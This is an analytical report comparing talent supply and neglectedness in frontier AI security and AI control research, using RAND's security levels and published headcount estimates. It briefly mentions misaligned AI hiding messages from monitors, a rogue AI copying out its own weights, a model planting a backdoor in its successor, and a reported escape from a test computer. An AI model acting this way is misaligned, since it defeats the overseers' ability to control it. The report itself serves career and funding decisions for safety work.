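# Talent supply and neglectedness in AI security work and AI control research

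## What are AI security work and AI control research, and what does it mean for one to be neglected?

AI security work and AI control research both aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Security work protects AI models and the computers that run them from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Control research looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert the people who oversee it. Security work can draw on cybersecurity, a large and established profession, while control is a young research field with few practitioners. Career advisers and grantmakers recommend both, sometimes to the same people, so they need some idea of where the next recruit or dollar would do more good.

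### Who the attacker is

In security work the attacker is a person, either an outsider, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, or an insider, such as an employee who copies files to a personal account. Specialists worry most about a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they bundle everything expensive about a model into something a thief can copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that cost, but still needs the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

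In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo, who both worked on the RAND report, point out that anyone with access to a model can remove its safety measures fairly easily. They conclude that a developer who had solved every other safety problem could still lose the benefit if the model were stolen.

A routine task in AI security is tightening access to a model's weights. An engineer reviews the accounts that can read the weights, removes access from those that don't need it, has the remaining users run the model through an interface that prevents copying, and logs what they do. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

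In control research, the attacker is the AI system itself. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, describes control as designing and testing safety measures that hold up when an AI system intentionally tries to defeat them. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed and ask what would happen next. The Institute calls control research nascent and doubts that current methods work reliably past a certain level of AI capability, because human auditors eventually cannot keep up.

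A typical control task is to test whether anyone would notice misbehaviour by an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision. Researchers build a mock version of a company's computer systems, have a stand-in AI attempt something harmful there, and see whether the monitoring software and human reviewers catch it. In one reported case of misbehaviour, Anthropic's model Mythos escaped an isolated test computer during its training, according to *AI security*, a 2026 career profile from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers.

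### Where the two overlap

Companies had to guard against untrustworthy insiders long before they had AI agents. Security teams give employees only the access their jobs require, make certain actions depend on a second person's approval, keep logs, and check them for unusual patterns. Such measures appear throughout RAND's recommendations. Control researchers treat software with much the same suspicion, and the AI Security Institute lists applications of cybersecurity among promising control methods.

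This borrowing has limits. 80,000 Hours accepts that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its users did not intend, could act like a human attacker, but it lists several differences. The AI may have wider access to internal systems than any single employee. It can act across them faster than people can intervene, and it may be able to hide messages to other AI systems in text that looks innocent. Monitoring built to catch a dishonest accountant might miss all this. Finding out requires new research, which is a large part of why control exists as a field.

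Some work could count as either security or control. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal restricted information to employees who aren't authorized to see it. The remedy is to limit what the assistant can access. This is security work if the company is worried about a spy on its staff and control work if it is worried about the assistant itself, but the engineer changes the same permissions in both cases.

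People who survey these fields draw the boundaries in different places. 80,000 Hours treats control as one part of AI security, alongside defence against outside attackers and the verification of AI agreements. The AI Security Institute has a Control team, a separate Safeguards team that works against misuse, and an alignment team, though few cybersecurity professionals would consider alignment part of their field. Lahav and Nevo propose a deliberately broad category that includes using AI for cyber offence and defence as well as protecting AI.

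The boundary that matters most for a headcount comes from Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. She starts from a textbook definition of security, the protection of information systems against unauthorised use, and picks out five problems that need more people:

- securing model weights and algorithms against theft
- authorisation systems that prevent misuse
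- secure ways to verify what computing power is being used for
- protocols for safely using the work of AI systems that nobody fully trusts
- preventing, detecting and responding to "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs outside its developer's control

The last two are the same as control research, or nearly so. But Chaver excludes work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, such as experiments on scheming (an AI's covert pursuit of its own goals). Her estimate of the security workforce therefore includes a control researcher who designs access rules for AI agents, but probably excludes a colleague who spends the year training models to misbehave in a test environment. Every count of either field depends on a similar choice. Adding a security count to a control count can count the same person twice, and subtracting control from security requires a boundary that the people doing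 the work have not defined.

### RAND's five security levels

"AI security" also covers jobs of very different difficulty. RAND's report defines five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, roughly one person with limited skill, several days and up to $1,000. SL2 covers opportunistic attempts by a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 covers criminal syndicates, on the order of ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money but start with access. SL4 covers standard operations by leading state hacking groups, comparable to 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. SL5 covers the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion.

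RAND defines SL5, the top of its scale, more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the attacker, but at SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available. No public record shows which levels the leading AI companies have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

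The levels matter for labour because many more people can deliver SL2 than SL5. RAND's two lowest levels consist mostly of good industry practice, and a company gets a fair amount of that protection by renting computers from a modern cloud provider. By SL4, RAND calls for a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and can find previously unknown software flaws by itself. Catastrophe-focused AI security, which aims to prevent the worst outcomes, such as a state stealing frontier model weights, mostly requires these higher levels.

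AI security work also needs people who are not programmers. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. The experts in their workshop ranked human intelligence, or spying through personal contact, first among the threats. A researcher can give away a valuable idea in a conversation at a conference, which a firewall can't prevent. Some of the relevant specialists therefore work in personnel vetting and counter-espionage, and a count of software engineers would miss them.

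### What "neglected" means

The idea that a small field deserves more help comes from a method for comparing problems. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a charity-research project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a formal version in late 2014. The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each a precise meaning:

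- **Importance** (or scale) is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem.
- **Tractability** (or solvability) is the share of the problem that a doubling of the current effort would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is how few people or dollars the problem receives at present.

Neglectedness matters because work on a problem has diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded field finds the easy work already done. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares this to picking fruit from a tree, where the low branches empty first. It also uses the rule of thumb that, of two problems similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

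The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give neglectedness far more weight than they have justified. 80,000 Hours itself attaches conditions to the factor, and at least three of them are directly relevant to AI security and control.

Neglect is a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Ageing research has few specialists partly because many scientists think ageing is very hard to do anything about, and a newcomer should take that view seriously. A shortage of control researchers is encouraging if it exists because hardly anyone has heard of the field, but less so if able people have looked at it and concluded that a sufficiently clever AI will beat any safeguard.

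Narrow problems also look more neglected than broad ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which will look more pressing than "global health" because someone picked it out as an especially promising part of the whole. Comparing AI control with cybersecurity makes control look tiny because it sets one specialised problem against an entire profession. A fairer comparison would be with something like stopping states from stealing frontier model weights, and Chaver describes most work on protecting AI from human attackers as highly neglected too.

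The last condition concerns indirect effort, which is work that helps with a problem but is done for another purpose. 80,000 Hours normally excludes this work when it scores neglectedness and accounts for it under tractability instead, because doubling direct effort speeds up progress less on a problem that advances mostly through indirect effort. AI security benefits from a great deal of indirect effort. For example, a cloud company that improves its login system for its banking customers also protects the AI developers who rent its machines. Indirect effort on AI control is harder to find, although advances in ordinary insider-threat monitoring would count.

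### Few workers, few skills, little money

When people call a field "talent-constrained" or "neglected" they often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

A problem can be neglected in the sense that few people are working on it. This may only be because nobody has advertised the jobs. If thousands of engineers at banks and software firms could secure AI systems but have never considered it, recruitment, advice and decent pay will move some of them into the field fairly quickly.

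A field may be neglected because few people are *able* to work in it. Advertising does little to fix this, because the necessary experience takes time to gain. A company that wants to reach SL4, for example, needs people who have spent years defending networks against foreign intelligence services, and new graduates don't have that experience. Control research has a similar shortage if it requires people who can both run machine-learning experiments and think like an attacker.

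A field may instead have too little *money*, so that capable and willing people cannot find anyone to pay them, a problem that a grant fixes almost immediately.

The standard framework does not distinguish between these. 80,000 Hours' scoring table treats 100 full-time staff as equivalent to $10 million of annual spending, or $100,000 per person. That exchange rate makes sense where more funding readily leads to more hires, but not where the workers do not exist yet. The table also does not record how many people could do the job if asked.

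Chaver thinks a lack of skills is the main constraint on work on her five problems. She asks for mid-career security engineers from AI companies, national security or the largest cloud providers, people with deep knowledge of AI hardware and infrastructure, and people who can write technical standards. Her employer is inviting applications for funding. I would give her view some weight, but not too much, because she calls her investigation relatively shallow and a grantmaker is better placed to notice a lack of good applicants than a lack of grants.

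### The claim to test

The claim is that an extra person or dollar is worth more in one field than in the other, because security has a large labour pool and control does not. It doesn't specify which field, and the same facts support both answers.

The scarcity of researchers favours working on control if each recruit finds important experiments that nobody has run. In a field that small, one competent researcher might start a line of work that would otherwise not begin for years. This is not certain, because 80,000 Hours says that the returns to adding people may rise instead of fall while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. In that case, early recruits matter mainly because they make later ones more useful.

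The shortage of trained people makes it easier for a donor to turn money into finished work in security than in control. A donor who pays for a security engineer can hire someone who already knows the trade, and 80,000 Hours tells such people to start applying for jobs right away. A donor who wants another control researcher may have to pay for training first, then find someone senior to supervise the new researcher. Each new control researcher could be worth more than each new security engineer even if each dollar spent on control buys less, so a donor and a job-seeker looking at the same headcount could reasonably choose different fields.

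How well cybersecurity skills transfer to control research depends on how much of the work is security engineering and how much is experimental machine learning. 80,000 Hours says that cybersecurity professionals have exactly the right skills for control, because they know how to break systems and how to defend them against unexpected threats. If so, both fields can recruit from the large cybersecurity labour pool, and control is short of people mostly because few of them have moved into it. But the AI Security Institute advertises for research scientists as well as engineers, and it wants realistic stand-ins for misaligned AI and methods for examining a model's internals for signs of trouble. A network defender would need to learn a good deal of machine learning to build those.

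## How many people work on each?

Nobody keeps a register of either field, so published headcounts are estimates. For each one, a person or small team listed organisations or research topics and guessed how many people do the relevant work. Most estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job. The figures for control range from 11 FTEs to about 100. The most specific figure for catastrophe-focused security is 40 to 60.

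### Control researchers

The lowest figure for control is 11 FTEs, from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. That is just under 2% of the 604 FTEs he estimated across 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He also gave each organisation a single category, and only Redwood Research, with 10 FTEs, and Luthien, with one, are labelled "AI control".

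The single label hides most of the control research done inside larger organisations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research group Arb, avoids this problem by sorting the field by research agenda and letting the same people appear under several. Its database lists Redwood, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on control. McAleese counts four of those five under other categories: the Institute's 50 FTEs under evaluations, Anthropic's 40 under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety. The 11 therefore leaves out any control researchers among those 135 people, and the Institute has a whole team of them.

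Arb estimates that 5 to 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on control, a range too wide to be very useful. Its reviewers used public information, spent about two hours on each agenda and say they are specialists in almost none of them. They found 22 pieces of control research from the year ending November 2025.

They also list monitoring an AI's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) as a separate agenda, with 10 to 100 FTEs. Reading that reasoning to catch an AI scheming is arguably control research, and including it could double the control count or more.

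The most recent figures come from an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 July 2026. Its author, who wants about eight times as much effort on alignment as on control, adjusted McAleese's list using their own judgement and estimated that about 40 out of 750 FTEs at established organisations and research groups work on control. The estimate rises to about 100 out of 1,500 when it includes less established independent researchers, people on fellowships and university AI safety groups.

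Growth explains very little of the jump from 11 to 40. McAleese estimates that the whole technical AI safety field grows by 21% a year, and at that rate 11 FTEs would have grown to about 13 by July 2026. McAleese presumably classified the remaining researchers under other labels, so I think 40 is the better estimate for established groups, although the essay doesn't show where the extra researchers work.

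The essay gives the figure of 100 in full-time equivalents, but a student in a university group or someone on a short fellowship probably contributes much less than a full-time researcher. It is safer to read the figure as roughly 100 people with some involvement in control.

### Why the counts miss people inside AI companies

Readers of McAleese's post were surprised at how few safety researchers he found at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and tried to include the teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time, and that the companies had been growing quickly. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, not the 30 he had listed.

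Another commenter noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than those he published in 2022. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, the true current total may also be higher than his estimate, by 50 to 100%. That would put technical AI safety at roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

I would discount this somewhat, because McAleese also changed his method. He now assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the figures for early years, whether or not he overlooked anyone, and makes the field's growth look slower than it was. His headline estimates, 300 FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year.

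The count of company staff also depends on what qualifies as safety work. The *Shallow review* puts "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour during or after training, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", because the teams that finish models at most AI companies do it. That agenda has nearly as many people as McAleese's entire list. Including them would mean counting engineers who make a commercial product behave better as safety researchers.

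Control has a smaller version of the same problem. An engineer who builds monitoring for a company's internal coding agents is doing control work, but may never publish a paper or appear on a safety team's web page. McAleese's method would probably miss this person, and the July essay might too, since it started from his list. As companies use more AI agents in their own work, I expect this group to grow faster than the number of people who write papers about control.

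### People working on catastrophe-focused security

McAleese's list also labels five organisations "AI security". Realm Labs and Palisade Research have 6 FTEs each, and Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI have 3 each, for a total of 21. This is a poor measure of AI security work because it leaves out RAND, whose report defined the five security levels, and all the security teams at AI companies. RAND is also missing from McAleese's separate list of policy organisations, which has about 500 FTEs.

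Chaver's January 2026 survey is much closer to what we want to know. She listed the organisations working on each of her five infrastructure security problems and estimated how many people at each organisation contribute to relevant projects. She concludes that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on these problems with existential risk in mind, and that their work adds up to roughly 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. This means the average contributor spends between a third and a half of a full-time job on them.

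She estimates theft and tampering separately, which turns the five problems into six rows:

- **Theft of model weights and algorithms:** 30 to 40 people, on work such as putting SL5 into practice
- **Tampering with models:** 30 to 50 people, on work such as filtering training data and anticipating sabotage during development
- **Verifying what computing power is being used for:** 20 to 30 people
- **Using untrusted AI labour securely:** 5 to 15 people, on work such as designing permissions for AI workers and monitoring them inside a company
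- **Authorisation systems against misuse:** 2 to 10 people, on work such as identity checks for customers and restrictions built into chips
- **Rogue deployments:** 1 to 5 people, on work such as monitoring a company's network boundary and planning how to respond

The rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, and her total of 120 is near the middle. Without the tampering row, they would add up to at most 100, so her total must include it.

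The two problems that resemble control, untrusted AI labour and rogue deployments, have 6 to 20 people working on them in total. Rogue deployments has the fewest people of any problem, but authorisation against misuse, where the attacker is a human, has a lower estimate than untrusted AI labour. Some problems in ordinary AI security therefore have about as few people as those that involve a hostile AI, so a newcomer who wants an uncrowded problem can find one in either area.

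These figures are rough. Chaver says she probably missed independent researchers and work that isn't public. Her wording also covers anyone who *has worked* on advancing these problems, so the 120 may include people who have since moved on. The estimate of 40 to 60 FTEs is a better guide to the amount of current work, but she doesn't break it down by problem.

Chaver's choice of problems affects the total even more than these gaps do. The same table includes three areas that she left off the shortlist: protecting critical infrastructure (150 to 200 contributors), securing code written by AI (120 to 150) and "epistemic security", such as watermarks that identify AI-generated material (150 to 200). Counting their combined 420 to 550 contributors as AI security would make the field about five times as large as in her count. But these areas mostly protect other things from the effects of AI,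 whereas the shortlist is about protecting and containing AI systems themselves.

### People who belong in both counts

*Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a guide that appears to accompany Chaver's survey, says the problem of using untrusted AI is "also called AI control" and refers readers to Redwood's research. A Redwood researcher who designs ways to use an untrusted AI could therefore be counted among McAleese's 11 control FTEs, the 40 in the July essay and Chaver's 120 security contributors.

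Adding Chaver's 120 people to the essay's wider count of about 100 gives a combined total of about 220 for the two fields. If everyone in Chaver's two control-like rows also appears in the essay's count, that total includes between 6 and 20 people twice. This overlap hardly changes the combined figure, but 20 people would be a fifth of the control field.

The simplest correction is to assign those two rows to control, which leaves 82 to 130 people in security. If they work the same hours on average as Chaver's other contributors, they amount to roughly 35 to 55 FTEs.

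Even this correction is approximate, because the rows mix human and AI attackers. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* counts a rogue AI copying its own weights out of the company as theft, and suggests a project on how an AI might do this at a company with SL3 or SL4 protection. Someone who took up that project would appear in Chaver's row for theft, even though they would be studying a hostile AI.

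The row for untrusted AI has the opposite problem. In one of the guide's scenarios, a model doing research for the company passes its successor a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a person can trigger later. The AI carries out the sabotage, but the attacker is the human who planted the backdoor.

### The two fields side by side

| Estimate | Who it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604 FTEs | All technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations | September 2025 | McAleese |
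| 11 FTEs | Two organisations labelled AI control | September 2025 | McAleese |
| 21 FTEs | Five organisations labelled AI security | September 2025 | McAleese |
| 5 to 50 FTEs | Control as a research agenda, from public information | November 2025 | *Shallow review* |
| About 120 people, or 40 to 60 FTEs | Five infrastructure security problems, including two that resemble control | January 2026 | Chaver |
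| 6 to 20 people | The two control-like problems alone | January 2026 | Sum of two rows in Chaver |
| About 40 of 750 FTEs | Control at established organisations and research groups | July 2026 | LessWrong essay |
| About 100 of 1,500 FTEs | Control, including independents, fellowships and university groups | July 2026 | LessWrong essay |

The fairest comparison is between the 35 to 55 FTEs left in catastrophe-focused security and the roughly 40 FTEs doing control research at established groups. These are effectively the same size. The wider counts are also similar, with 82 to 130 people who have contributed to security and about 100 with some involvement in control. I wouldn't be surprised if any of these estimates were off by a factor of two, given how they were made, so a gap of ten or twenty people isn't meaningful.

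Published figures can make either field look smaller, mainly because they differ in whom they include. By McAleese's labels, security has almost twice as many FTEs as control. But the July essay's wider count of control is about twice Chaver's count of security FTEs.

The gap in dates is less of a problem. Chaver's survey is six months older than the essay. If security grew at the 21 to 26% a year that McAleese's figures suggest for technical safety as a whole, it would have grown by about a tenth in that time. But none of these sources gives a growth rate for either field alone, and a field of 40 people can change quickly when one company or government hires a new team.

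### Security staff at AI companies

The comparison changes a lot if security includes everyone who does security work at an AI company. These companies have to protect laptops, office networks, customer accounts and rented cloud servers, as well as model weights. Most of the engineers who do this probably aren't among Chaver's 120, unless their projects also help solve one of the five problems. Chaver calls security work at a leading AI company the most direct way to work on these problems, but notes that it focuses on short-term, urgent needs.

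A full count of these employees would probably be several times larger than either specialised field. For example, if five companies each had 50 security staff, they would employ 250 people, about twice Chaver's total. Even that would be a tiny fraction of the general cybersecurity profession, which employs millions.

Not all of these employees are working to prevent catastrophes, since much of what they do would be familiar at a bank or an online shop. They still matter, because a state that wants to steal a model has to get past the company's ordinary defences first, and the people who maintain those defences could move to harder problems without changing employer. Far fewer people could move into control work in this way, because until recently few companies had any reason to guard against their own AI systems.

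## Can frontier AI security hire from the existing cybersecurity profession?

AI companies can fill most of their security jobs from the existing cybersecurity profession. About five million people worldwide do cybersecurity work, and much of what they know applies to AI systems with little change. The supply is much smaller for AI security work aimed at preventing catastrophes. Few cybersecurity workers have defended a network against a hostile state, and fewer still are looking for a new job and would choose one protecting AI models.

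### How many people work in cybersecurity

The highest recent estimate of the cybersecurity workforce is 5,468,173 people, from *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) by ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies cybersecurity professionals. The method is too rough to justify such an exact figure. ISC2 starts with the United States, where it combines three kinds of estimate. It takes survey answers about how many security staff organisations employ and scales them up using government counts of businesses of each size. It adjusts outside figures, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of cybersecurity analysts, to fit its own definition. It also projects forward from previous years. ISC2 then uses the American result as the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable figures of their own. It leaves China and India out of the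 total because it found no reliable data for them.

The other global figure comes from CyberSeek, a joint project of a US government education programme, the labour-data firm Lightcast and CompTIA, which trains and certifies IT workers. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) puts the workforce at 4.97 million, with a range of 4.4 to 5.5 million. CyberSeek counted 716,000 workers in the United States in January 2019 and 1.1 million by 2023.

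These totals include many people who work on security only part of the time. CyberSeek counts IT staff with significant security duties alongside the specialists. In ISC2's 2024 sample, only 19% of respondents spent their whole week on security, and about a third spent less than half of it. If these respondents are typical and each spends the midpoint of their chosen time band on security, ISC2's 5.5 million people do the work of roughly 3.4 million full-time specialists.

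The profession's growth has also slowed. ISC2 estimated that the workforce grew 8.7% between 2022 and 2023 but 0.1% the following year, when it shrank 2.7% in North America.

### What the "workforce gap" measures

Alongside its headcount for 2024, ISC2 published a workforce gap of 4,763,963 people, which is easy to mistake for nearly five million vacancies. The calculation is:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

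"Staff wanted" means the number of staff that survey respondents think their organisations need to be properly secure. If a hospital has ten security staff and its security manager believes it needs 18, it adds eight people to the first bracket, even if its finance department has frozen hiring.

ISC2 states that the gap is not an estimate of job openings, and that layoffs and hiring freezes don't reduce it because the need remains. This is how the gap could grow by 19.1% in a year when the workforce hardly grew and a quarter of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments. Respondents gave lack of budget as the main cause of their shortages. The gap includes China and India but the headcount does not, so the ratio between them is meaningless.

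ISC2 dropped the estimate a year later. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 people, who rated a lack of skills as a bigger problem than a lack of staff. 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% in 2024. A smaller survey, reported in SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), also found that more organisations considered skills gaps the greater problem (60%) than a shortage of staff (40%). Both bodies sell training or certification, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It still fits what respondents told ISC2 about budgets, since an employer that can't afford more staff will want more from the staff it has.

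CyberSeek measures shortage differently, by comparing the number of available workers with the number of jobs employers advertise. This at least reflects what employers do, but the ratio changes too quickly to measure the supply of trained people. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) gave 69 workers for every 100 openings. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* shows 83 for the year to January 2024, and by June 2025 CompTIA was reporting 74. The number of advertised jobs changed most, falling from 663,434 in the year before June 2023 to about 457,000 in the year to April 2024, then rising to 514,359 in the year after that.

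### A weaker job market, except for experienced people

American employers have since cut back again. The staffing firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) gives CyberSN's earlier totals as 273,498 in 2023, 244,911 in 2024 and 320,210 in 2025. Much of the fall therefore reverses an unusually busy 2025, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024.

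Another dataset, from a consortium founded by Cisco, shows that demand across the G7 countries rose by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026). The two studies cover different countries and months and use different sources of adverts. Neither measures how many people employers hired.

A slow job market should make it easier for AI developers to recruit. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 24% of respondents reported security layoffs at their organisations, rising to 33% in cloud services, one of the industries AI companies most want to hire from. Of all respondents, 28% had considered changing careers because of the state of the job market.

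But much of the slack is probably among people whom frontier AI security needs least. The SANS survey found that automation is reducing the analyst jobs in which newcomers used to learn the trade. It also found that experienced professionals remain the hardest to recruit, as Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reports. In the G7 data, adverts with senior titles grew by 65% and those with junior titles by 5.9%, though senior titles still made up only 6.7% of the total.

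Other employers now also want people who can secure AI. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that US postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026, to about 2,400. That is 1% of all cybersecurity postings, but many times the size of the catastrophe-focused field. Many of these engineers will secure systems such as a bank's chatbot or an insurer's document search, and a bank can pay them well.

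### Which skills transfer

80,000 Hours argues that AI context is much easier to pick up than security. Most security roles require mainly conceptual knowledge of AI, which a recruit can study alone or learn at work, whereas the habit of looking for ways a system could fail takes years of practice. 80,000 Hours adds that most AI safety leaders know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience. Some propose ideas without realising that cybersecurity people have already worked on them, and an experienced colleague can help them avoid duplicating that work.

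Several existing specialities are clearly useful for AI security. Network security engineers can protect model weights and data centres. Cryptographers can build ways to prove where an AI system's output came from. Hardware specialists can design chips and packaging that reveal tampering, which inspectors would need in order to verify an agreement limiting AI development. Red-teamers can test a company's defences by attacking them. People from intelligence agencies know how state hackers choose and pursue a target.

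An engineer who has spent ten years protecting a bank's encryption keys knows how to restrict access, keep secrets in dedicated hardware and record each use. She also knows what an attacker does with a forgotten administrator account. Protecting model weights is a harder version of the same job, because the files are very large, many machines have to hold them at once to serve customers, and researchers want to experiment with them every day. She would still have to learn how AI companies train and run models.

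Another reason to expect skills to transfer, according to Chaver, is that security problems are well defined and many of the techniques already exist, so a newcomer can make concrete progress sooner than in more speculative areas of AI safety. The problems on her shortlist also share methods, so someone who finds one intractable should be able to switch to another without retraining.

Several respondents in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) thought a short course or fellowship could give enough AI context to talented people, or to those with one to three years of relevant experience. They made an exception for technical AI research.

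80,000 Hours says demand is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for "the rare person" who combines deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning. The claim that AI context is easy to acquire is therefore weakest for some of the hardest posts to fill. 80,000 Hours also thanks Chaver for helping with its profile, so the two are not fully independent sources.

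Many jobs in the profession also have little to do with engineering. Governance and risk management was the most common focus in ISC2's 2024 sample, at 16%, followed by management at 14%, and another 6% worked in audit. Zorz reports that governance, risk and compliance jobs rose from 9.4% of US postings in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026, while adverts for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, fell by nearly half in a year. Compliance staff could help, since Chaver wants people who can write technical standards, but they can't build the defences those standards describe.

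### Why the usable pool is much smaller

Chaver hopes to find mid-career engineers in frontier AI companies, national security and the "hyperscalers" that run the largest clouds. These are among the few places where anyone can gain long experience of defending enormous computer systems against governments. She also wants organisations outside the AI companies to have attackers with state-level skill available to test whatever they build.

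People with deep technical skills were scarce in cybersecurity long before model weights became a security concern. *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*, a 2019 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that CSIS interviews in 2010 found only about 1,000 US specialists able to design secure systems, write safe code and create new defensive tools, while the country needed 10,000 to 30,000. These figures are old and come from interviews, so they give only a rough sense of the gap between supply and need. Universities did little to close the gap over the following years. As of 2016, only one of the 36 leading US computer science programmes required its students to take a cybersecurity course.

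Location and nationality narrow the pool further. 80,000 Hours says much of the most important work is in the United States, with Britain second, and advises recruits that eligibility for a security clearance keeps important options open. Many private employers don't require a clearance, but engineers who can't get one can't do some government work and may never learn what intelligence agencies know about the attackers.

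Pay seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. 80,000 Hours says that even nonprofits and small companies can match the salaries of other security jobs, that governments pay less, and that frontier AI companies pay a lot. But a nonprofit may be competing with the AI companies for the same few engineers. Ordinary employers are competing too. Help Net Security reports that US cybersecurity adverts asking for AI skills offer a median salary 14.9% above the median for the profession.

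A recruit also has to care about catastrophic risk, or at least be willing to work on it. According to 80,000 Hours, far fewer security professionals concentrate on worst-case scenarios than on modest harms from current models. One reason is that most of their employers pay them to prevent data breaches, ransomware and trouble with regulators. One instructor who teaches AI security to working professionals thinks years of exaggerated marketing have left many of them sceptical of any claim about AI. The instructor also finds that students are often alarmed by the time the course ends, though people who sign up for AI security training are probably easier to persuade than their colleagues.

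Working conditions will put some people off. 80,000 Hours warns that staff at small organisations may have little supervision and no colleagues with security experience, and that what they build may not be used much. A senior engineer used to a department of 200 people may reasonably prefer to stay there.

### From five million people to about two hundred

The table below turns these constraints into numbers. All the fractions are illustrative. Three of them use shares of ISC2's 2024 survey sample, which may not represent the whole profession, and the other three are guesses.

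| Requirement | Fraction kept | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in cybersecurity | – | 5,000,000 | Rounded from ISC2 and CyberSeek |
| Works mainly on system architecture, secure development, access management, security testing or cryptography | 22% | 1,100,000 | Illustrative, from ISC2's sample |
| Spends at least three quarters of the week on security | 42% | 460,000 | Illustrative, from ISC2's sample |
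| Has substantial experience at a frontier AI company, a hyperscaler or a national security agency | 5% | 23,000 | Illustrative guess |
| Can work in the US or Britain, and get a clearance if the job needs one | 50% | 12,000 | Illustrative guess |
| Is actively looking for a new cybersecurity job | 18% | 2,100 | Illustrative, from ISC2's sample |
| Would choose catastrophe-focused AI security on the terms offered | 10% | 210 | Illustrative guess |

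Halving all three guesses gives about 26 people, and doubling them gives about 1,700. If hardware expertise were also required, and 5% of candidates had it (another illustrative figure), the central estimate would fall to about ten.

Multiplying is also valid only if the requirements are unrelated, and they aren't. People who have worked in national security are more likely to be eligible for a clearance and probably more likely to worry about foreign spies, which would make the true number higher. But the best engineers may be less likely to be looking for work, because their employers try hard to keep them.

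Chaver counted about 120 contributors to the field. Even 210 candidates, a tiny fraction of the cybersecurity profession, could therefore more than double the number of people protecting frontier AI, if there were jobs for them.

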